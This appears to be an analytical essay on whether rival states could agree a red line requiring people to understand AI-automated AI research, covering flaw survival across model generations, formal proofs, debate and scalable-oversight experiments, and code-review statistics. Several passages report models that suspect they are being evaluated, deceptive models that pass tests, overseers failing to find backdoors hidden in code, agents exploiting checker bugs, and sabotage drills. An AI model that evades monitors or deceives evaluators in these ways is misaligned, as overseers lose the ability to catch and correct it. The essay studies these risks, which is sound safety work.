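If people have the same 50 percent chance of finding the flaw in every generation, it has a 3 percent chance of surviving five generations. If they have a 5 percent chance each time, it has a 77 percent chance of surviving that long. In both cases people will almost certainly find it eventually. But if their chance of finding it starts at 50 percent and halves with every generation, as they follow less and less of the research, the flaw may never be found. It has about a 30 percent chance of surviving five generations and about a 29 percent chance of surviving forever, so looking for longer hardly helps after the first few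 generations.

These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out several ways to recover from a flaw. Some flaws cause obvious failures that people can notice. A successor trained from scratch may not inherit the flaw, and a laboratory that has kept its old models can go back to the last one it understood. The claim that people who lose understanding can never correct their course is therefore probably too strong. But going back requires knowing which model was the last good one, and more work is lost with each generation. A laboratory six generations further on would have to discard all six while its rivals kept going.

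Bodkin and his co-authors expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything too difficult for experts to follow. If they are right, this is fairly good news for the comprehension criterion. A laboratory whose researchers could understand the work but don't have time could comply by slowing down or hiring more of them. If the work were too difficult for experts to follow, no amount of time or money would satisfy the criterion, and it would amount to a ban.

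### Why rival states might agree on this

Under an automation criterion, each state would like its rivals to obey the line but would prefer to be exempt itself, since fast research gives it an advantage. But a system that its own makers can't explain also endangers the state that builds it, which would probably suffer along with everyone else if the system got out of control. Every state therefore has some reason to want nobody, including itself, to build such a system.

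That interest may not be enough to make anyone hold back. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes, and uses game theory to analyse whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice.

A made-up example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that building a successor nobody understands is worth 10 points to the state that builds it. It also has a 5 percent chance of going out of control, which would cost each of two rival states 150 points. One state's expected result is then:

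| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0 | −7.5 |
| **State builds** | +2.5 | −4.6 |

Whatever the rival does, the state does better by building. The same is true for the rival, so both build and each gets −4.6, although both could have had 0. A red line could change this if crossing it brought a penalty of more than about 3 points, because each state would then do better by holding back. In this example, the deterrent response would not have to be drastic.

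The result depends heavily on the assumed 5 percent risk. If both governments put the risk above roughly 7 percent, each would hold back even without an agreement, because it would expect more damage to itself than gain. If they put it much below 5 percent, both would see building as a good bet. Nobody knows the real figure, so two governments that want to avoid unexplained systems could still seriously disagree about whether a particular one was worth the risk.

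A comprehension line would also require states to give up less than an automation line. Laboratory A could keep automating nearly everything, which might make the line easier for an ambitious government to accept.

### Four things a team might understand

"Understanding the results" can mean several things, and a laboratory may manage some of them without the others. Suppose an agent proposes penalising long chains of thought during training, so that the next model answers faster. The team could understand:

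- **The purpose and design of the change.** They know why they want shorter reasoning, which alternatives they considered and what they expect to lose.
- **How the code behaves.** They know how it measures length and what it does when an answer gets cut off halfway.
- **Why the experiment came out as it did.** If the test score rose, they can tell whether the model reasons better or whether the grader just prefers short answers.
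- **Why the finished model acts as it does.** If the model now skips a safety check on some tasks, they can explain what inside it produces that behaviour.

The last is much the hardest, since nobody writes a model's weights by hand.

Bodkin and colleagues require different levels of understanding for different parts of the research. They ask for deep understanding of the design, the behaviour of the code, and the process, meaning how the research proceeded and why the team made its decisions. They ask for good familiarity and appropriate diligence with the findings and their analysis. A team can pass even if it draws the wrong scientific conclusion, as long as it knows what it did and what the results were. They require very little understanding of the model's internal workings.

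### A version precise enough to test

A red line between states would need to specify who has to understand what, how well and by when. Drawing mainly on Bodkin and his co-authors' standard, one version might be:

*A laboratory may not use an AI-produced change in a successor system unless the people responsible for the change can explain, without AI help and at the time they approve it, its purpose and design, how its code behaves and can fail, and what the experiments showed. A laboratory crosses the line if independent examiners find that its people cannot do this and it uses the change anyway.*

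The people responsible are those who directed the work and accepted its results, however little of it they did themselves. For each important aspect, at least one member of the team must be able to answer questions about it, which is how large research groups already work. An outside consultant or another AI that could explain the change wouldn't count.

The rule would also need a definition of "change", since agents make far too many small edits for anyone to explain each one. Bodkin and his co-authors use the idea of a contribution, a meaningful piece of work that alters the company's products or beliefs. It might be a new training recipe or dataset, and might contain hundreds of edits. A red line would sensibly start with contributions that affect what a model learns, how the laboratory tests it or how people control it.

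Bodkin and his co-authors want evidence that a team already had this understanding when it approved the work. They would not accept last-minute cramming, because a team could then approve first and study later. But if the only expert on an important system resigns, the colleagues who keep building on it would have about two months to learn how it works.

Under this version, a single failed examination does not cross the line. If it did, one researcher's poor performance could start an international crisis. The laboratory would instead have to pause the affected work and close the gap in understanding. Other states would have grounds for a deterrent response only if the laboratory carried on regardless.

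An independent body would also have to judge how well people understand the results. AI Safety Connect complained in September that the companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and asked governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent bodies verify.

### Nobody fully understands the networks people build either

One objection is that people didn't understand neural networks even before AI started building them. In principle, a programmer could make any network readable by turning it into an enormous decision tree of "if" statements, but *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* points out that people still wouldn't understand it.

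Human researchers also adopt methods they can't explain. In 2020, Noam Shazeer of Google published several small changes to a standard network component that improved language models. He did not explain why they worked and credited "divine benevolence". One of them, SwiGLU, became common in leading models. A red line that required a full explanation of everything would have prohibited a good deal of successful human research, and any state could have accused any other of crossing it.

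Bodkin and his co-authors reply that the standard should require only what human-led research already achieves. They do not expect a team to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, or to go beyond the understanding of deep learning that "prevails in the industry". People who wrote their own training code generally knew what it did and why they had written it, even if the finished model surprised them. Bodkin and his co-authors want teams to keep that level of understanding when agents write the code.

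This makes the criterion feasible but considerably weaker. Laboratory B might now pass, because its staff could meet most of the standard by knowing how the opaque method works as software, how the agent arrived at it and what the experiments showed, even though nobody can say why the method produces better models. A strict examiner might still fail them, because the grading rules require a team to explain why its software works. It is unclear whether that includes explaining why a training method works, and a treaty would have to specify this. One option is to ask the team when they would expect the method to fail, which B's staff probably couldn't answer.

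The standard might also fall over time. If every company understands less, the industry norm drops, and a laboratory can meet it while knowing less each year. States could instead use a fixed baseline, such as what teams could explain before agents did most of the coding, though it would be of little use for judging methods invented later.

The largest concession is that a team could understand its whole process and still produce a dangerous model, just as Shazeer's readers could implement his component perfectly without knowing why it helped. Passing the test would mean that people can trace what they changed and have a reasonable chance of repairing it, but not that the model is safe.

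In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that a deceptive model might behave well whenever people tested it, so evaluators should also ask whether developers understand "what sort of model they got and why they got it". The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable. Hubinger acknowledged that nobody knew how to prove this sort of understanding, and doubted whether anyone had yet understood a model well enough to catch its dangerous failures. He noted that correctly predicting a model's behaviour would not be proof, because a developer could do so by training a similar model and seeing what it did.

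Hubinger also suggested a fallback in case AI progress was slow enough. Developers would have to explain exactly why each failure had happened. This would restore part of what Bodkin and his co-authors give up, since it applies to the finished model, and it would give inspectors a definite list of incidents to ask about. But it works only while the failures are small enough to recover from, and Hubinger expected that at some point they might not be.

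## The case that human comprehension is the wrong test

### A proof that nobody has read

The comprehension criterion assumes that people shouldn't rely on a result they don't understand. Mathematicians got a counterexample to that assumption in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof in prose. McBurnett writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that no human has read through the code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

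Mathematicians are nevertheless sure it is true. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. It accepts a step only if that step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. This doesn't require understanding the ideas in the proof, so a very long proof takes more computing time but is otherwise no harder to check.

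Proof checkers can have bugs, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike of them in 2026, after AI became very good at finding flaws. Some people worried that agents might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers by different programmers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner built one that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

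Alpöge's proof passed all of this within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for full confidence. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly the vetted statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Six checkers accepted it too, after a five-hour run that Rubinstein describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

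Human understanding played almost no part in establishing any of this. Requiring it might even have made the result less certain, since a referee working through tens of thousands of pages would miss errors that a proof-checking kernel would catch. Formal proofs are also taking much less time and labour to produce. Hales recalls that formally proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If mathematicians can accept a theorem on these terms, it is unclear why a laboratory should have to explain its training code.

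For some parts of AI research, a red line probably shouldn't require human understanding. Suppose an agent rewrites the code that spreads training over thousands of chips, and also writes a formal proof that the new code computes the same thing as the old code on every input. That proof is better evidence that the two versions are equivalent than a researcher's explanation of how the new code works, so a sensible red line would accept the proof instead.

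### Why "this model is safe" is not a theorem

A checker guarantees that the theorem, as written, follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to make sure that it is the theorem people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The real theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The formal version also allows zero, because Lean's natural numbers include it, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

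People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the false version. A true statement that covers less than people think is a bigger problem. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader told that a paper has checked code could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem.

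Even in pure mathematics, a statement can be too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the exceptional cases.

"This model is safe" is much further from an exact statement, because "safe" is hard to define mathematically. The model itself is a definite list of numbers, its weights, and researchers have proved modest facts about small networks, for example that a slight change in brightness will never alter how a network labels a particular picture. To define "safe", a laboratory might try "the model never deceives its users". If deceiving means saying something false, the definition includes honest mistakes but misses misleading half-truths. If it means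 trying to create a false belief, the laboratory needs mathematical definitions of trying and of the user's beliefs.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, lists non-deception, not seeking power and accepting correction among the properties that are hard to define and score. He adds that some underlying questions are still open, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions in a high-stress situation. A proof built on a poor definition might be worse than no proof, because it would impress people who never looked at the definition.

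Machine checking can greatly reduce what people have to understand, from 17 million lines to a statement of a few lines, but they still have to understand the statement. Nobody yet has a statement worth proving about a successor system. A laboratory could use formal proofs for much of its software and still need people who could explain why it trains the model the way it does and what the experiments showed.

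In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight they can share, which the AI proofs have so far failed to do. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics, and a worried rival state has little use for insight into prime numbers. But understanding can also come later. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, unlike other recent AI proofs, has been unpacked by human experts. Mathematicians can take years to do this without putting anyone at risk, but a laboratory can't if it trains its next model on an unexplained method in the meantime.

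### Letting AI check AI

Where no theorem is available, other AI systems could do the checking. This is one form of scalable oversight, which researchers quoted by Bodkin and colleagues define as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. In a common design called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Debate is meant to make bad arguments easier to spot by having an equally capable opponent point out what is wrong with them. Google DeepMind has proposed a hierarchy in which monitors that use little compute read everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones.

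There is a fairly good argument for preferring AI review to human inspection. An AI reviewer can read every line as fast as other agents write it, then reread it with different instructions, and it doesn't get bored. People who must sign off on more than they can read will either hold everything up or sign without reading. Delays would also slow research on making AI safe, which AI could perhaps speed up too. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Lermen cites more recent work at Anthropic, where autonomous agents propose and test their own ideas on how a weak supervisor could train a stronger model.

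Some staff at the leading companies want to take people out of routine inspection. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a fully automated research system by 2028. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described the steps by which organisations adopt AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that he puts Anthropic on the third step and "pushing toward" the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents and people look only at exceptions. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that staff now have little choice but to have another copy of the company's Astra model read what Astra produces. He thought people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier.

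A laboratory that worked like this could still have to explain to outsiders why its system was safe enough. In nuclear power and other hazardous industries, operators write a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a claim such as "this plant is safe to run" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. An AI company could claim that a successor cannot sabotage its own safety tests, and support this with results showing that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness to do so. According to Lermen, Google DeepMind researchers built tests for these abilities in 2025 and concluded that the models of the time did not yet show concerning levels of either.

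A safety case like that one doesn't require anybody to understand how agents designed the model. But it holds only while models lack the relevant ability, and GPT-6.2 Astra already suspects in most runs that somebody is examining it. The safety case also needs a competent reader, because a regulator who can't tell whether the evidence supports the claims is in the same position as a researcher who approves an agent's code without understanding it.

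### How weaker overseers do in tests

Experiments on debate offer some evidence that a weaker judge can supervise stronger systems. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue over questions about a story that the judge could not read. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 percent for weaker models and from 60 to 88 percent for people.

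The judges in that experiment lacked information, which debaters could supply by quoting from the story. A lack of ability may be harder to make up for. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges consistently did better with debate than with a single adviser arguing for an answer that might be wrong. Debate also worked better than leaving the judge alone when the debaters could see something the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where everyone saw the same question.

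The least encouraging figures come from *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues. They matched overseers against stronger systems in four games and measured the difference in strength on the Elo scale, which chess players use. At a gap of 400 points, where a chess player would expect to take about one point in eleven, they estimated these success rates for the overseer:

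| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Finding hidden backdoors is the closest of the four to reviewing an agent's research code. If an overseer had a 10 percent chance of finding an inherited flaw in each generation, the flaw would have a 59 percent chance of surviving five generations. A laboratory could improve on this by having each model supervise one only slightly stronger than itself, but then the supervision has to work at every step.

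These experiments used short tasks with known answers and models that are now old. Newer overseers are no doubt better in absolute terms, but so are the systems they would oversee. Giving the overseer more to read may not help either, since Astra missed more violations in the AI Security Institute's tests when it could also see the other model's reasoning.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The automatic reviews that companies do use are therefore not the methods researchers have tested most carefully.

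These results are evidence against any plan that relies on a single reader, whether human or AI. They don't show that people would do better. A human reviewer is also a weaker overseer, and a persuasive agent can mislead a person who sincerely believes they have understood.

### What a summary can lose

Even a laboratory that trusts its AI overseers will want to tell its staff what the agents are doing. Lermen's main argument is that it can do so only by shrinking the record enormously. He imagines 10,000 agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens (roughly, words) per second:

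*10,000 agents × 1,000 tokens × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1 trillion tokens a day*

A thousand researchers reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week can together read about 100 million words a day. The agents therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers can read. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, and if the number of agents grows at that rate, the ratio will reach about a million within four years.

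The first figure may be too high, because the speed comes from a smaller model on Nvidia's fast chips and agents spend time waiting for experiments. But Anthropic already runs about three times as many agents as Lermen assumes, and even a ratio ten times lower would not change much.

At 10,000 to one, a 500-word page represents 5 million words, or about 50 novels. If the page is a random sample, it will show common habits but will almost never include a one-time act. Something that agents did in 10,000 places has about a 63 percent chance of appearing, while something they did once has a 0.01 percent chance. If an AI overseer chooses what goes on the page, it has to decide what matters before anybody knows what has gone wrong. A failed experiment that it leaves out as uninteresting may have been the only sign that a new training method makes models less honest.

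The overseer may also share the flaw it is meant to detect, especially if it is another copy of the same model. Lermen points out that automated oversight requires a trustworthy overseer, and that building one is among the problems alignment research is supposed to solve.

Some of what people need to know may never be recorded. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, the model mentioned in about 1 percent of transcripts that it might be under evaluation, but tools that read its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29 percent. An overseer that read every transcript perfectly would have missed most of those cases. People may not notice the omissions either because, according to Lermen, they tend to stop double-checking an automated process after the first few rounds come out fine.

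A defender of AI oversight can answer that even the head of a human laboratory doesn't read every notebook, and that most of what agents write is dead ends and routine work. On this view, people need to be able to follow only the relatively few changes that end up in the next model. This is a good answer, but it accepts much of the comprehension criterion, which also applies to those changes and not to every token.

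The Riemann proof shows that a summary is trustworthy when its claims can be checked. Sernau's version is over 200 times shorter than Alpöge's, but a checker confirmed that it proves the same theorems. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers, written with AI help, is 265 pages long. It does not prove thirteen numbered hypotheses outright, but Rubinstein discloses this, and readers can look up the missing parts in the Lean code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, similarly divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to its source.

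A research summary for a laboratory's staff could at least mark what it leaves out and link each claim to the full record, as the guide and the atlas do. AI would do most of the reading, but people would need to be able to open the record at any point and follow what they found there. An exam taken without AI help would test that ability.

### A project its makers understand and its rivals fear

All of this concerns whether the builders will keep control of what they build. But Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to fear a state that does keep control, and the comprehension criterion does not address that fear. Laboratory A, whose staff can explain every change, could pass every examination and still gain a decisive military advantage.

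Nuclear history suggests that fear of a rival's dominance is enough to bring states close to war, even without any worry that the physicists don't understand their bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

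A rough calculation shows when a comprehension line would reassure a rival. Let *p* be the chance that the builders lose control, and *q* the chance that, if they keep it, they use the system to dominate the rival. If the rival thinks both outcomes equally bad, its chance of disaster is

*p + (1 − p) × q*

Suppose that a comprehension line cuts *p* from 20 percent to 2 percent. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two columns would appear with any similar ones:

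| | Builder is an ally (*q* = 10%) | Builder is an enemy (*q* = 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| **No comprehension line** | 28% | 84% |
| **Comprehension line** | 12% | 80% |

A comprehension line cuts an ally's risk by more than half but hardly helps an enemy. The enemy's chance of being dominated rises from 64 to 78 percent, because the builder is more likely to end up with a system that works. Such a line might cover most of what Britain and Canada fear from American laboratories. China would have much less reason to accept it as a substitute for limits on American power, and the United States would have much less reason to accept it as a substitute for limits on Chinese power.

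Fear of dominance also weakens states' shared interest in avoiding systems that nobody understands. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the thinking in a future race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and think officials could accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

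The dominance argument depends on the large assumption that AI would convert into military power too quickly for other states to counter it. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that it could. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure, or a new generation of drones, might let one state subdue others while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the nuclear deterrent as well, for example through a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. The second level may be much further away than the first, because new weapons usually need factories and field tests, which take time and are hard to hide, but no government is likely to risk its survival on that estimate.

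A defender of the comprehension criterion can reply that a single red line doesn't have to address every danger. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on guarding against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did not limit either side's strength, but both still thought it worth having. They agreed to limits on missiles separately the following year.

Rivals would therefore need a second red line to cover dominance, and it would have to measure something other than understanding. It could limit the pace of development, through the computing caps or waiting periods already described, or it could limit what finished models can do. But the state that is behind cares most about the size of the gap, and the state in the lead has the least reason to agree to limit it.

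The second line would not replace the first, because Laboratory B could obey every limit on speed and still train its next model with a method nobody can explain. The two lines would also need different responses. A state whose laboratory has stopped understanding its own work may welcome a warning and be willing to pause, but a warning alone is unlikely to stop a state that is pulling ahead, because that state is getting what it wanted.

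## Does human review show understanding?

Software teams already keep records of their code reviews, which might show whether people understand what AI produces. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which lists the lines to add and remove and explains why. Automatic tests run on the new version. A colleague then reads the lines, asks questions or requests corrections, and approves the request once satisfied. The programmer can then merge the change into the main program.

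Review coverage is the share of AI-produced changes that a person has examined before they go into use. If agents produce 1,000 changes in a month and people examine 700 of them, coverage is 70 percent. This is a convenient indicator for a comprehension line because a laboratory could calculate it from logs it already has, without testing its staff.

Code review is related to understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty, and a 2014 study in which participation in reviews predicted the quality of the released software. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) says that review also spreads knowledge through a team and helps new members settle in. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual review as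 having few reviewers, a short discussion and a quick approval.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues have a useful term for what a coverage figure leaves out. They say people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for example by catching errors. The oversight gap is then

*oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved*

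Coverage concerns only the second of these quantities. Suppose people review 70 percent of agents' changes in both January and June, but in January the agents mostly fix bugs and in June they also choose the training data. Coverage is the same, yet the gap has probably widened, because a mistake in the unreviewed 30 percent can now do much more damage.

Chan and his co-authors think automation could narrow or widen the gap. Agents leave fuller logs than people do, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. But agents also produce far more work to check, companies may employ fewer people to check it, and researchers who give up hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

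Several of their proposed measures would help to find out which is happening:

- Software could record how much time researchers spend reviewing AI output, compared with designing experiments or writing code themselves.
- Staff could report how far AI shaped each major decision, such as starting a large training run, and what oversight they exercised over it.
- In a sealed-off copy of the company's systems, an AI model could follow instructions to sabotage experiments, while the company counts how often its overseers catch it.
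- For a random sample of AI outputs, the company could record who reviewed each one and how, which defects came to light, and how long that took.

The last measure comes closest to capturing the gap itself. If reviewed changes have as many defects in use as unreviewed ones, the reviews are probably achieving little, unless reviewers chose the riskier changes to read. A company could rule that out by choosing at random which changes get a careful review. But Chan and his co-authors expect this measure to take the most effort. Companies may disagree about whether a quick glance counts as a review, and undiscovered defects aren't counted. Bodkin and colleagues add that defect rates lag behind events, and that nobody has said what rate would mean automation had gone too far.

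### How much can people read?

Even with the best intentions, people can only read so much. Suppose that 100 researchers each review code for two hours a day, at 400 lines an hour. Together they read

*100 × 2 × 400 = 80,000 lines a day*

If the laboratory's agents write 2 million lines a day, people can read at most 4 percent of them.

A reading speed of 400 lines an hour is somewhat optimistic. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) found that 200 lines an hour or fewer was an effective rate for programmers checking their own exercises, who caught more than half of their defects at that speed. In an often-cited 2006 study at the technology company Cisco, reviewers who went faster than about 450 lines an hour usually caught fewer defects than average. At 200 lines an hour, the ceiling in the example falls to 2 percent, and the laboratory would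 need 5,000 reviewers to read everything.

The number of lines matters much more than the reading speed, and 2 million is an invented figure. A rough estimate can instead start from the open-source projects that Bodkin and his co-authors studied, where the median regular contributor submitted about 6,260 lines of changes in the first quarter of 2024, or nearly 100 per working day. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If their earlier output was close to the open-source median, 100 of them would now ship about 77,000 lines per working day.

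| Reading speed | Ceiling at 2 million lines a day | Ceiling at 77,000 lines a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 2% | 52% |
| 400 lines an hour | 4% | 100% |

So human review may still be possible. Anthropic's engineers may have started from a higher or lower level than open-source contributors, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 26 for the true figure to be 2 million lines.

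The share of agent-written code that a laboratory can read depends on which code it counts. Agents write many scripts for experiments that fail, and these never become part of the main program. A laboratory that counts only merged code might be able to read nearly all of it, while one that counts everything its agents write might read only a few percent. Neither count is quite right for a comprehension line. A throwaway script can determine which training method goes into the next model, so a mistake in it can matter more than one in permanent code.

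Reviewers also have to read more than code. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a system that wrote over 166 research papers in 417 hours, nearly ten a day. A researcher with two hours a day for review could not read ten papers properly, let alone the code and data behind them.

### What happened in open-source projects

The best evidence on how review has changed comes from public code. Bodkin and his co-authors examined 2,135 repositories (shared stores of code) from 224 organisations that develop AI. Contributors merged between 54,000 and 162,000 changes into these repositories each quarter. The study compared the first three months of 2024, when coding agents had not yet left detectable traces, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. It counted a change as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks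 of submission.

The researchers identified AI-written changes by the traces that some tools leave, such as a line crediting Claude. By the end of the period, 17 percent of all changes had such a trace. The true share must be higher, because many tools leave none. The researchers put 42 accounts in a separate group because each had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. These "fleet operators" appear to use automation, but they were selected by volume alone, so AI did not necessarily write their code.

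| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of merged changes that a person reviewed** | | |
| No detected AI use | 78% | 79% |
| Detected AI use | – | 71% |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% |
| **Human comments per 1,000 lines reviewed** | | |
| No detected AI use | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | – | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 1.8 | 0.8 |

For changes without detected AI use, coverage stayed near 80 percent while comments per line fell by more than half. Someone looking only at coverage would have missed that drop.

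The monthly figures also suggest that comments became so sparse because changes grew much longer while reviewers still left roughly one comment on each. In early 2024, the average reviewed change in this group had about 370 lines and received 1.4 comments. By June 2026, it had about 600 lines and received 1.1. Coverage doesn't reflect this, because it counts each change once, whether it has six lines or 600.

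Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less attention. The code may have become cleaner, or an AI reviewer may have raised the obvious problems first. Some of the extra lines are in program-generated files that nobody would comment on. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Still, regular contributors' median output had nearly tripled, and it would be surprising if reviewers' time to read it had grown as much.

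The differences in coverage between groups are less reliable than they look. The review rate for AI-written changes was about eight percentage points lower than for other changes, but the gap disappears when projects are weighted by number of contributors instead of number of changes, so a few very busy projects may explain it. Restricting the sample to repositories that were active throughout raises the share of high-volume accounts' changes that people reviewed in June 2026 from 20 to 44 percent.

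However, the high-volume accounts' share of merged changes grew from about 5 percent in early 2024 to 15 percent in the second quarter of 2026. This was the main reason coverage across all three groups fell from about 76 to 68 percent, even though ordinary contributors got as much review as before. A laboratory could similarly keep its normal standards for people's work while a few automated accounts wrote a growing share of the code.

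Frontier laboratories may do better or worse than these projects. They can require employees to review code, which is harder with volunteers, but they also automate more and face more pressure to move fast. Bodkin and his co-authors found no frontier laboratory that had published figures on how well its staff understand agents' work. Google has said that its engineers approve the code AI writes for it. Its review coverage may therefore be close to 100 percent on paper, but outsiders cannot tell from that how closely anyone reads the code.

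### Who counts as a reviewer?

When an agent writes a change, it is unclear whether the person who gave the instructions is a reviewer or the author. In a sample of public projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent-written changes, while the equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent. They found that agents' work got more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

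In the same sample, over half of merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 this had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written changes. Developers seem to have become less willing to merge agents' work unseen. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so if many of them were only checking work they had requested themselves.

AI reviewers also make human review harder to count. Duma and colleagues looked at 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found that 39 percent had a recorded review, but most of those had been reviewed only by AI. People took part in reviewing 16 percent of the total. Of their comments, 28 percent were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix the formatting, and the comments that the researchers classed as human review included "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). In repositories with both agent-written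 and human-written pull requests, people reviewed about 30 percent of each, so low human coverage wasn't unique to agents' work.

AI reviews should not count towards coverage in a comprehension line, however good they become, because they don't show that any person understands the change. Their quality has also been uneven. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 pull requests and reports that developers merged 45 percent of those with only AI reviews, compared with 68 percent of those with only human reviews. The AI reviewers' comments on rejected or abandoned changes often gave developers little they could act on.

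Another problem with using a colleague's review as evidence is that the comprehension line sketched earlier requires the people who directed the work and accepted its results to understand the change. A careful review by somebody else may catch errors, but it doesn't show that the responsible researcher has even read the code. Reviews by the responsible researcher would be more relevant, but the usual definition of coverage excludes them.

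### What people learn from code they did not write

If people read less of the code and write almost none of it, they may also become worse at understanding it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. A randomly chosen half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could produce complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

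Programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

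The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people working without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. It was smallest on questions about reading code. Reviewers mainly need these two skills, and the results are more worrying for finding errors than for reading code.

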